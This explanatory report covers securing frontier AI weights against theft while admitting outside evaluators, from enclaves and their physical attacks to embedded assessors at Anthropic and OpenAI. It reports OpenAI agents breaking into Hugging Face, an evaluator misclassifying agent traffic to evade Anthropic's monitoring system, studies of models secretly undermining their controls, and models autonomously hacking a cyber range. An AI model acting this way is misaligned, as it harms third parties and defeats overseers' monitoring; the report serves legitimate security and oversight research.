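Both trials put questions to a model and scored the answers, so they show little about access to internals. Pour Demain's prototype is more relevant because it used an interpretability tool that copies out activations. It ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave increased the running time by 33 to 38 percent. They work for Tinfoil, which sells enclave services and supplied the platform, but they explain the figure in enough detail for others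 to check it.

Most of the slowdown occurs because the tool requires the CPU to send each instruction to the GPU (the type of chip that runs most large models) separately. A GPU normally replays a recorded sequence of instructions for each token, but the tool can't access the steps within a replay. An enclave encrypts the traffic between CPU and GPU, and encrypting many small messages takes longer than encrypting a few. With normal replay, the enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by only 6.7 percent.

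The percentages leave out a larger slowdown, which comes from the tool used to look inside the model. In one set of timings, a job took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool but no enclave, and 2.168 seconds with both. The tool therefore added 1.122 seconds, and the enclave added another 0.601. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better-designed tool could add less time by turning off replay only for the layers under study.

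The largest models need many machines working together, and *Double Blind Evals* names clusters of enclaves as the next milestone. The glass-box paper describes the underlying enclave technology as "production-ready" but says that somebody still has to build and test the menu of analyses. SL5 also requires much stronger security than commercial use does.

### Today's chips against the draft standard

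The draft SL5 standard has detailed requirements for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models. Thiergart and colleagues compare these requirements with what chips on the market offer, using NVIDIA's Blackwell chips as the example.

| Requirement | What the draft demands | Current chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory isolation | The accelerator itself keeps the rest of the computer out of its memory, and no administrator can override it | Blackwell depends on the CPU's enclave for this |
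| Encrypted links | Encryption covers everything that passes between accelerators, and data stays encrypted on its way to and from each one | NVIDIA's chips encrypt the main data but not all the information around it |
| Tamper protection | Physical protection covers every place where data is unencrypted, including the computing cores | Makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against |
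| Signed operations | The accelerator checks a signature on all code, down to the small routines that make up a job | Blackwell depends on the CPU's enclave for code verification |
| Defence against composition attacks | Nobody can combine approved operations to extract data | Current chips have no mechanism for this |

The draft does not list links between accelerators among Blackwell's gaps. The entry on encryption comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's enclaves. It found that some messages between the CPU and the GPU had encrypted contents but unencrypted information about how they were queued. This is much less serious than if the weights themselves were readable. The study also notes that NVIDIA's proprietary components make security analysis difficult. A state has more time and people to reverse-engineer them than most researchers who might report a flaw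 to the company.

The dependence on the CPU is more serious. An NVIDIA enclave combines a GPU with a CPU enclave, usually from Intel or AMD, and a flaw in either part can undermine the whole enclave. The draft calls for an accelerator that protects itself even if someone has taken over the rest of the computer. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, doesn't require users to trust the CPU, and its firmware checks that tasks run in an approved order. Thiergart and colleagues consider it promising, but it is not a commercial product.

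A company can't add most of these features to chips it already owns. Thiergart and colleagues warn that chip makers have to design them in before manufacturing begins, which takes years. They list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for the Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found no standard criterion for building an accelerator enclave.

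Unlike the other requirements, defence against composition attacks needs no help from the chip maker if the company runs only combined operations it has checked in advance. This requirement also matters most for outside researchers, because they can attempt a composition attack through the menu without physical access to the hardware.

### Breaking an enclave for less than $1,000

Researchers published three physical attacks on CPU enclaves in 2025. In each, they placed a small device between a server's memory and the rest of the machine.

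| Attack | Researchers' institutions | Cost of equipment | Memory type | Enclaves broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham, Durham | Under €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Up to $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, and the figure for WireTap comes from Keysight (2025), an equipment maker. TEE.fail works against DDR5, the newer type of memory, so newer servers are vulnerable too. An earlier estimate put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

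All the attacks exploit the way servers encrypt memory. An enclave encrypts data before storing it, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Someone who can watch the memory can recognise repeats and sometimes work out a secret from them. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers did not have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel weakened the encryption so that server enclaves could protect up to a terabyte. An enclave for a large model needs that capacity.

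TEE.fail is the most relevant of the three to AI. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key used to sign attestations from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted. With that key, they could produce valid attestations for programs running with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running GPU work outside any enclave, by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which did not require compromising the GPU.

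In the glass-box design, the company releases the key to the weights once the attestation passes the company's checks. If an attacker controlled the machine and could forge the attestation, the company would send the key to an ordinary computer that the attacker could read.

Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as out of scope and tell users to make sure they trust whoever runs the machines. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't change how its current chips encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on limiting the damage from physical attacks, concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic.

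Even the weakest attacker on RAND's scale could afford the equipment, but carrying out the attacks is harder. Someone has to install the device in the right server, and for TEE.fail the attacker also needs control of the operating system, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A hobbyist can meet both conditions on a computer at home. Meeting them in an AI company's data centre would take an organised operation, which is well within a state's abilities.

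Some attacks on enclaves need no device. *Proof of Cloud*, a 2025 paper on tying an enclave to a known data centre, cites several that start from control of the host computer's software, including Heckler, which uses malicious interrupts. Outsiders might gain such control through a GPU program. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, describes two methods that corrupt a graphics card's memory and give the attacker full control of the computer. Researchers showed these on consumer and workstation cards, not on enclaves, and an enclave should stay secure even if an attacker controls its host. But they are a good reason to let outsiders choose from a menu rather than run any GPU code they like.

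### Does a guarded building solve the problem?

Chip makers reason that an enclave in a guarded data centre doesn't have to resist physical attack, because the guards do that. This reasoning suits a company that keeps its own weights in its own building. The company can also list every processor it has installed and refuse to release keys to any other. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, which would make a key taken from an attacker's own machine useless.

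Guards are much less effective against people who are authorized to be there. Technicians routinely replace faulty memory, and the device sits where memory plugs in. A state could recruit a technician to install the device and an administrator to provide control of the operating system, or recruit one person to do both. The draft's escorts and two-person rule make this harder, but RAND's strongest attacker can spend years looking for the right people.

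The attacker could also tamper with the hardware before it arrives. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. They want companies to inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays and to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. Sampling works less well against a few doctored chips than against a fault that every chip shares. If 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 are doctored and the company examines 500 at random, it has only about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one, even if it recognises every doctored chip it examines. The US government has a programme of trusted chip suppliers, but private companies can use it only if they are working on a government contract.

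An insider or a backdoor still has to get the weights out. In an air-gapped network with a tight cap on outgoing data, a thief who breaks the enclave can access the weights but has no quick way to remove them. An encryption key is small enough that it could still get out, and Chuang and colleagues extracted keys. The company can reduce this risk by using a separate key for each encrypted drive of weights and never storing it on a server whose memory someone could monitor.

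A state could attack through the technician, the administrator or the chip factory whether or not the company admits evaluators. If it stole an evaluator's login or recruited the evaluator, it could run only the analyses on the menu, so the extra risk from admitting evaluators depends mostly on the menu and the output check. The enclave's weakness against physical attack is therefore not much of a reason to keep evaluators out, though it is a reason to worry about the weights.

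The glass-box paper describes three deployment arrangements that divide trust differently between the parties. If the evaluator or a neutral organisation hosts the enclave, the weights sit in the host's building, even if only in encrypted form, and a state can attack the host's technicians and deliveries instead of the company's. The host would need protection as strong as the company's own.

Hosting the enclave at the company protects the weights best but gives the evaluator the weakest proof, because the evaluator has to trust a machine that the company can open. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing attested test results in a public registry so that users can check that a model passed. A company that carried out a TEE.fail attack on its own server could publish results for a test that never took place. A large company would risk a great deal by doing this, and an evaluator could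 inspect the servers, but the attestation alone would not rule out faked results.

### Hardware that never gives up the weights

An enclave is a protected mode of an ordinary chip, and that chip could also run a program that prints out the weights. RAND's sealed device, which some specialists call a secure weight module, would have no function for printing them out. It might erase its contents if somebody tried to open it, a response that the draft SL5 standard also suggests for accelerators.

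The device would remove two of the enclave's weaknesses. A forged attestation would not help a thief get the weights out of a device that can't release them, though the company would still have to be sure it was loading them into a genuine device. The design would also include physical protection from the start.

A sealed device would be hard to build for a leading model. Pour Demain's prototype needed eight accelerators for 744 billion weights, so a model with trillions would need a sealed cluster, which nobody could open for repairs without destroying the copy of the weights inside. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* discusses a more extreme idea, chips with the weights built into the metal. It concludes that these are possible in theory but unlikely to meet the industry's needs, because each design would need its own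 manufacturing process and companies change their models often.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible projects. A project to "implement" enclaves for key parts of AI systems came fourth in importance, and one to "develop" a secure weight module came eighth. The different verbs reflect how far along each technology is.

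The module as RAND describes it is worse for researchers than an enclave, because they could not read activations. A designer could add a menu of analyses like the glass-box one, but the module is secure because it does so little, and a thief might combine each added function with others. The company would also have to choose the menu before sealing the device, or allow updates and protect the update process against the same attackers.

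### The highest level an enclave can support

ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concludes in a position paper that confidential computing, the technology behind enclaves, is not enough on its own to secure an entire system. RAND and the Task Force don't assign a security level to an enclave alone, but their definitions allow an estimate.

| Arrangement | Highest plausible level | What limits it |
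| --- | --- | --- |
| An enclave alone, with no special protection for the building or staff | SL2 | An insider could attach a device |
| An enclave in the company's guarded data centre, with reviewed code and capped output | SL4 | A top-priority state operation could use insiders or doctored parts |
| An enclave of today's chips in an air-gapped Weight Enclave | SL5 only if the other defences would reach it without the enclave | The chips fall short of the draft's requirements |
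| The same, with chips that meet the draft | Possibly SL5 | Nobody has tested such a system against a capable attacker |

The first estimate follows from RAND's rule that SL3 must protect against insiders. An OC3 attacker, who may have $1 million and a job at the data centre, could easily afford an attack with a $1,000 device. The second estimate is close to RAND's view, since its SL4 benchmark includes enclaves among many other measures. But the benchmark's SL4 network hardware supports only a simple interface for queries and perhaps training. A company that offered remote evaluators a menu of analyses would have to show that the menu was about as hard to abuse as that interface.

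Enclaves are still useful at SL5, where they would protect the weights from an intruder who has taken over the servers' software but has no physical access to the machines. Even with enclaves, the air gap would prevent remote access, so an outside researcher would have to run the analyses from inside a Red Zone.

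## Can outside researchers work inside the secured site?

An air gap rules out remote work, but a company can still bring a few researchers into the building and treat them much like employees. Anthropic and OpenAI started doing this in 2026, in their ordinary offices. Nobody has tried it in a building that meets the draft SL5 standard. The terms of these arrangements so far suggest that a few supervised visitors don't have to add much risk to the weights. The main drawbacks are that the researchers are less independent and readers have to take their word for what they found.

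### From a login to a desk

People in the field call outside evaluators who work on site "embedded assessors." *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that on-site access is safer than remote access of the same depth. An on-site evaluator has no remote login for a thief to steal and uses the company's machines, where the company can log activity and cut off access at once. The security of the evaluator's own network then matters much less, though a state could still recruit the evaluator.

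The visitor does learn more of the company's know-how. Charnock and colleagues expect assessors to overhear conversations and notice systems outside their brief, and staff may tell them things that nobody would put in a document. A court could also force an evaluator to hand over its records, as one forced Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach at the bank. Charnock and colleagues suggest seating assessors away from unrelated work, holding their notes in escrow, screening whatever they take out, and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor. They point out that, with strong enough rules, an assessor might carry less know-how to a rival than an employee, who may be free to resign and join one directly.

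Bringing a researcher on site therefore lowers the risk to the weights and raises the risk to the know-how. A company worried mainly about foreign spies should like that trade-off, but one worried mainly about competitors may not.

Two early trials show what an evaluator can gain from working on site. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the system that monitors the company's AI agents. Changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read when they start) made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which was then much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and an evaluator with only a remote connection to the model would have been very unlikely to find it.

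The second trial went less smoothly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days, instead of the planned two, to find out why the agents had done it. Even on site, they couldn't query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly. There was also so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

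### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessment teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors.

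| Assessor and host | What the assessor examines | What the assessor can see of the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and safety practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data |
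| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, in order to monitor and debug them | Model internals |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Samples from saved versions, transcripts, monitoring records |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of the company's own alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their unedited reasoning |

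None of these tasks requires a copy of the weights. OpenAI offers its assessors "model checkpoints", which are sets of weights saved during training. But Charnock and colleagues note that a developer can let evaluators query a checkpoint through an API, as customers query a finished model. METR's brief at OpenAI refers to sampling from checkpoints, which means collecting their output.

Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, is the only one of OpenAI's four outside groups whose stated task is to analyse model internals. It also looks the least like an inspector, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this resembles contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. OpenAI has therefore shown that it will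 let outsiders study internals on its premises, but it has not yet shown that it will give a critic the same access.

Anthropic and OpenAI both supply the equipment that outside evaluators use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team of six uses Anthropic's machines and workspace. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI provides the devices and pays for the computing. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, may use some of its own tools and takes no fee. Supplying the equipment is sensible security, but it also lets the host company watch an evaluator develop its tests.

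OpenAI also reviews and approves each member of Transluce's team beforehand, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Under Anthropic's published criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

Both companies can hold back part of what the assessors write. Anthropic can require some redactions, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company has no veto over METR's publications. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but in Apollo's case it can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles give the company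 time to fix problems before publication.

Most of these terms do little to protect weights. Quoting an employee in a report, for example, doesn't help anyone copy a two-terabyte file. The terms protect know-how and reputation, and a company would probably want them even if its weights were safe. At SL5, a company would need to add the security rules, including the escorts and the ban on personal devices. It also couldn't allow a company laptop near the weights if an assessor can take that laptop out of the office.

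### Vetting someone for the top level

SL5 would involve much stricter vetting than OpenAI's approval of assessors. The draft standard has five Sensitivity Levels, and an assessor who only read transcripts might need a fairly low one. Someone who worked on model internals, as Goodfire's researchers do, would probably need a high one, which involves long disclosure forms as well as the limits on outside life and work.

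For example, the US government's form for security clearances, the SF-86, runs to more than 100 pages and covers about ten years of addresses and jobs, along with foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Government investigators then check the answers against official records and interview people who know the applicant.

A private company can ask the same questions, but it can't search an intelligence agency's files, so it might never learn that an applicant's old friend works for a foreign intelligence service. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough, and their updated draft also allows official investigations. Those can fail too. Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while selling CIA secrets to Moscow. The company therefore has to limit what a visitor could do, however good the vetting is.

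The breach at the Office of Personnel Management showed that completed forms like these are also worth stealing, because a list of someone's debts and foreign relatives is very useful to an intelligence recruiter. A small evaluation organisation should probably not keep such files on its own staff.

Getting a researcher cleared could easily take longer than the research itself. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and an official investigation for a high clearance often takes many months. The obvious remedy is to clear a pool of evaluators in advance, but somebody would have to pay for that, and the evaluators would have to accept the restrictions while they waited.

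The draft doesn't settle how to treat foreign nationals. US clearances go only to citizens, with narrow exceptions, so a company that relied on them would lose most foreign evaluators. Apollo Research began in London, and the sandbagging experiment came largely from the UK AI Security Institute. But many of the people who build models at American companies are also foreign nationals. A company is unlikely to exclude all of them, and it could screen evaluators the same way it screens its own foreign staff. Citizenship is also a poor test of loyalty. Aldrich Ames, for example, was an American CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union.

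### Findings that nobody else can check

Outsiders complained about OpenAI's programme as soon as it was announced. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that the assessors' briefs are very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

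The assessors also depend on the host's goodwill. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any further access it asks for. Transluce can appeal to executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to anyone outside. Gyges (2026) similarly argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared centre that hosts some of them. Gyges was writing in September, before Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports. That answers part of the complaint, but Anthropic could still end METR's access.

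METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows what an embedded assessor can and can't tell the public. METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in redactions it described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could at least list the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

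The missing evidence matters because another expert might have read it differently. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the whole field has this problem. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so they can't develop safety standards from opaque judgements, even those of experts. A trusted inspector's conclusions are therefore less useful here than in a field with agreed inspection methods.

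METR did use its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This suggests that Anthropic had not captured its evaluator. The redaction rules left METR able to publish an unwelcome verdict, but made it hard for anyone else to check whether it was right.

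OpenAI's terms are stricter for models it uses only internally, which are the models the draft SL5 standard is mainly meant for. Transluce may study at least one of these models, but it can't publish any results about them. The board's safety committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, so somebody besides the company's managers will read them. The public may never know whether the committee acts on the findings.

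Charnock and colleagues propose better terms, under which assessors would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep control of the text. The company could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the assessors would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Such rights help readers judge how far to trust a report, but they don't let anyone repeat the work.

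The closest a secured site could come to replication would be to have a second team work there at its own desks, using methods it chose itself. If the company has restricted access so tightly that adding six people would matter, the two teams could take turns at the same desks, which would take twice as long.

Taking turns would also reduce the risk that assessors who stay for years come to see things as their hosts do. If a company hosts six assessors at a time and replaces all six every year, 30 people will have worked there after five years. If it closes each account on the day its owner leaves, the risk to the weights stays roughly that of six people. But the risk to the know-how keeps growing, because all 30 remember how the company trains its models. Charnock and colleagues suggest having other staff from the evaluator's own office periodically review the findings, which is a simpler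 safeguard. At SL5, those staff would see only what the company had cleared for release, unless they too were vetted and worked on site.

Evaluators who work for a government and already hold clearances would avoid much of the delay. They could also read evidence that a company would never let a non-profit publish, and a state that already guards military secrets is well placed to protect these evaluators from foreign recruiters. But they answer to their government, which may have plans for the model and reasons to keep a finding quiet. They are a good fit for a company that needs someone trustworthy to examine the evidence, but much less useful if the public needs to see it.

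### Resident bank examiners

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he cited the supervisors who work inside banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), an American bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. The European Central Bank's inspectors visit for a set period with a set scope. The bank has to give them workstations in a secured, lockable office, and they have read-only access to the relevant systems.

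These rules show that a host can confine inspectors to one room and one task without controlling what they conclude. An AI company could copy the locked room and the read-only access almost unchanged for an assessor who reviews records. A researcher fine-tuning a model or editing its activations would need more than read-only access.

Placing outsiders inside an institution has a mixed record. Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for while OCC examiners worked on site. The OCC's 2017 review found that examiners had known in early 2010 of some 700 whistleblower complaints about the bank's sales practices, and found no sign in the agency's records that they had investigated further. The practice went on for years despite the examiners' access and legal authority.

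AI assessors differ from bank examiners in their power to act and their right to publish. Bank examiners can demand changes, and the bank can't send them home, but the law keeps most of what they find confidential. By contrast, METR can publish its verdict on Anthropic but can't order the company to do anything. The public tolerates secrecy from bank examiners partly because they can act on what they learn. An assessor with neither the power to act nor the right to publish would be of little use to anyone except the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes a similar point from the evaluator's side, that embedded work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

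Banks also differ from AI companies in what an examiner could leak. A leaked bank examination file can do serious damage, but leaked model weights would let whoever obtained them run the model itself.

### Nuclear inspectors

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) face a problem closer to the one at SL5, because they enter sites that hold some dangerous information. They check that a country isn't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under the agency's basic rules, routine inspections cover agreed "strategic points" within declared facilities, and the country's representatives may accompany the inspectors. Some visits are unannounced. Under an additional agreement that the agency drew up in 1997, a country can arrange "managed access", which lets it conceal sensitive details as long as the inspectors can still make this check.

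The IAEA must also get a country's consent for each named inspector, partly so that the country can protect industrial secrets. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its consent for several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. OpenAI has the same power over Transluce's staff. An AI company could weaken an assessment by refusing the evaluator's best people on security grounds, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether those grounds were real. An evaluator can at least reserve the right to publish each refusal, as Transluce has done for refusals of access.

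Inspectors who are limited to the sites a country declares can still detect a false declaration. In 1992, samples that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors took from North Korea's plants indicated that it had extracted plutonium more often than it had declared. But the agency also inspected Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s without discovering its secret nuclear weapons programme, which came to light only after the Gulf War. An AI company that chose which models and records its assessors could see might hide a problem in the same way, and even an honest company might leave out a record that mattered.

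Hosts have had reason to fear inspectors, too. In January 1999, American officials told *The New York Times* that US agents had worked under cover on the United Nations teams searching Iraq for chemical and other weapons. An AI company fears the same kind of infiltration through an evaluation organisation. The Iraq case is a good argument for vetting each evaluator separately, whatever the reputation of the organisation that sends them, though it doesn't follow that companies should keep evaluators out.

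The comparison with nuclear inspection is weakest on what can be checked. A country declares how much nuclear material it has, and an inspector can weigh the material or take a sample that several laboratories can test without learning how to build a bomb. An interpretability researcher often has no declared quantity to check. A second laboratory would need the model's activations to repeat the work, but these are too large to leave the site under a tight limit on outgoing data and may be too sensitive to release.

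Managed access would therefore suit AI companies best if they made specific, testable claims. Apollo's *Principles* proposes organising embedded work around such claims, and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will examine four, including that training did not encourage models to undermine their controls and that models haven't tried to do so during internal use. A company can work out in advance which records and models an assessor needs to test each claim and approve access to them, but it can't do this for a researcher who wants to explore a model's internals without a specific question in mind.

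## Do companies and regulators ask for both today?

Regulators in Europe and California already expect companies to protect their weights and to let outsiders assess their models. None of these regulators requires SL5, and no leading company claims to reach it, so the sharpest conflict between the two demands has not yet arisen. The best-known companies operate near SL3, where RAND's benchmarks still allow people to run their own code on the weights remotely if the output is limited. But AI is making attacks cheaper, so companies may have to tighten their security sooner than they planned.

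### Which attackers companies say they can stop

Anthropic gives the most detail. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security writer's summary of a 186-page document, the company designed its protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states with novel attacks, and says no other leading developer can stop them either.

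The insider exclusion used to be narrower. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models are. Before May 2025, it explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, according to the policy's public history (Anthropic, 2026). It now excludes all sophisticated insiders. That group would include a skilled spy among the embedded assessors, so Anthropic has let outsiders in without claiming that it could stop such a person, a risk it also takes with its employees.

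Other companies' published commitments are older, and Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's original report, reviewed some of them in 2025. Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 does not cover insiders. Google DeepMind's framework did recommend up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. In Nevo's reading, OpenAI committed to no concrete measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. xAI said in August 2025 that it could stop a motivated thief without state backing. All three companies may have done more since.

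The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that two people familiar with security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026: *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

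Anthropic's own documents support roughly the same rating, "just below SL3", because SL3 requires stopping an insider and Anthropic doesn't claim to stop a sophisticated one. The objection is still fair, since RAND could have missed defences that only an insider can see. Settling the matter would require letting an outsider inspect those defences.

A company near SL3 can't justify refusing remote research on the grounds that SL5 would forbid it, though it can fairly say that each extra person with access adds some risk.

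Companies are trying to reach higher security levels. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an effort that began in April and took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies are recruiting from intelligence agencies.

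Anthropic also cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. This is sensible, but an outside researcher who needs that access will have to compete with the company's own staff for fewer places.

None of this covers attacks by states. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks that isn't good enough, given how bad the theft of Anthropic's strongest unreleased model would be. Anthropic plans what it calls "moonshot" research into defences against the best-resourced attackers. But it doubts it can achieve this alone and cites RAND's 2024 judgement in support, according to learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *Responsible scaling policy v3*, an unofficial summary.

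### No confirmed theft so far

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have become public since. This is only mildly reassuring, because a state that had stolen a model would keep quiet and the company might never notice.

Outsiders did reach models in other ways in 2026. In April, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which works like a password for sending queries. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's strongest models, for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. The contractors took no weights, and the key only let them send queries.

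In September, American security agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of industrial-scale distillation, which requires only a model's answers, not its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models the firms allegedly copied.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, because someone who can no longer get what they want through queries has more reason to steal the model itself.

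### Attacks are getting cheaper

A security level describes which attackers would probably fail, so it can fall while the company's defences stay the same.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. The two OpenAI models broke into this one without human help in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Until April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

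The conditions made the attack easier. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. A real AI company has people watching for intruders, and anyone attempting the same attack with the public version of the model would first have to get past its safeguards.

Still, at $168 a run, an OC1 hobbyist with RAND's budget of $1,000 could afford about six such runs, and an OC3 group with $1 million could afford about 6,000. The hobbyist couldn't match a state, which can also bribe a technician or tamper with a delivery of chips, and a language model is much less help with those. But RAND's experts scored each method of attack in 2024, when a difficult break-in needed a team of skilled people. If a small criminal group with a strong model can now do what the experts expected only of a state's hackers,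 a company that met SL3 in 2024 may not meet it today.

Evidence from real attacks supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of Claude from December 2025 to August 2026 and describes attackers who work faster and against a wider range of targets with fewer resources. According to CyberScoop, the report shows that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. Even if this is true, states keep their other advantages. Defenders can use the same tools. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes a break-in that was part of a bug-hunting programme.

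Cheap attacks especially endanger small evaluation organisations. A state has a limited number of skilled hackers, so a non-profit with a dozen staff could once hope that it wasn't worth their time. If an attempt costs a few hundred dollars, an attacker can try every organisation that has a login. This strengthens the case for having evaluators work on the company's own machines.

The test that revealed the threat was itself outside research, so the threat is not a reason for companies to shut evaluators out. The institute, a government body, needed a model with its safeguards off but did not need the model's internals. A cautious security team might have refused to provide such a model.

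### What the rules require

The European Union has the most developed rules. Its AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and protect them with adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, explains how to comply. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish their approach to evaluation and cybersecurity.

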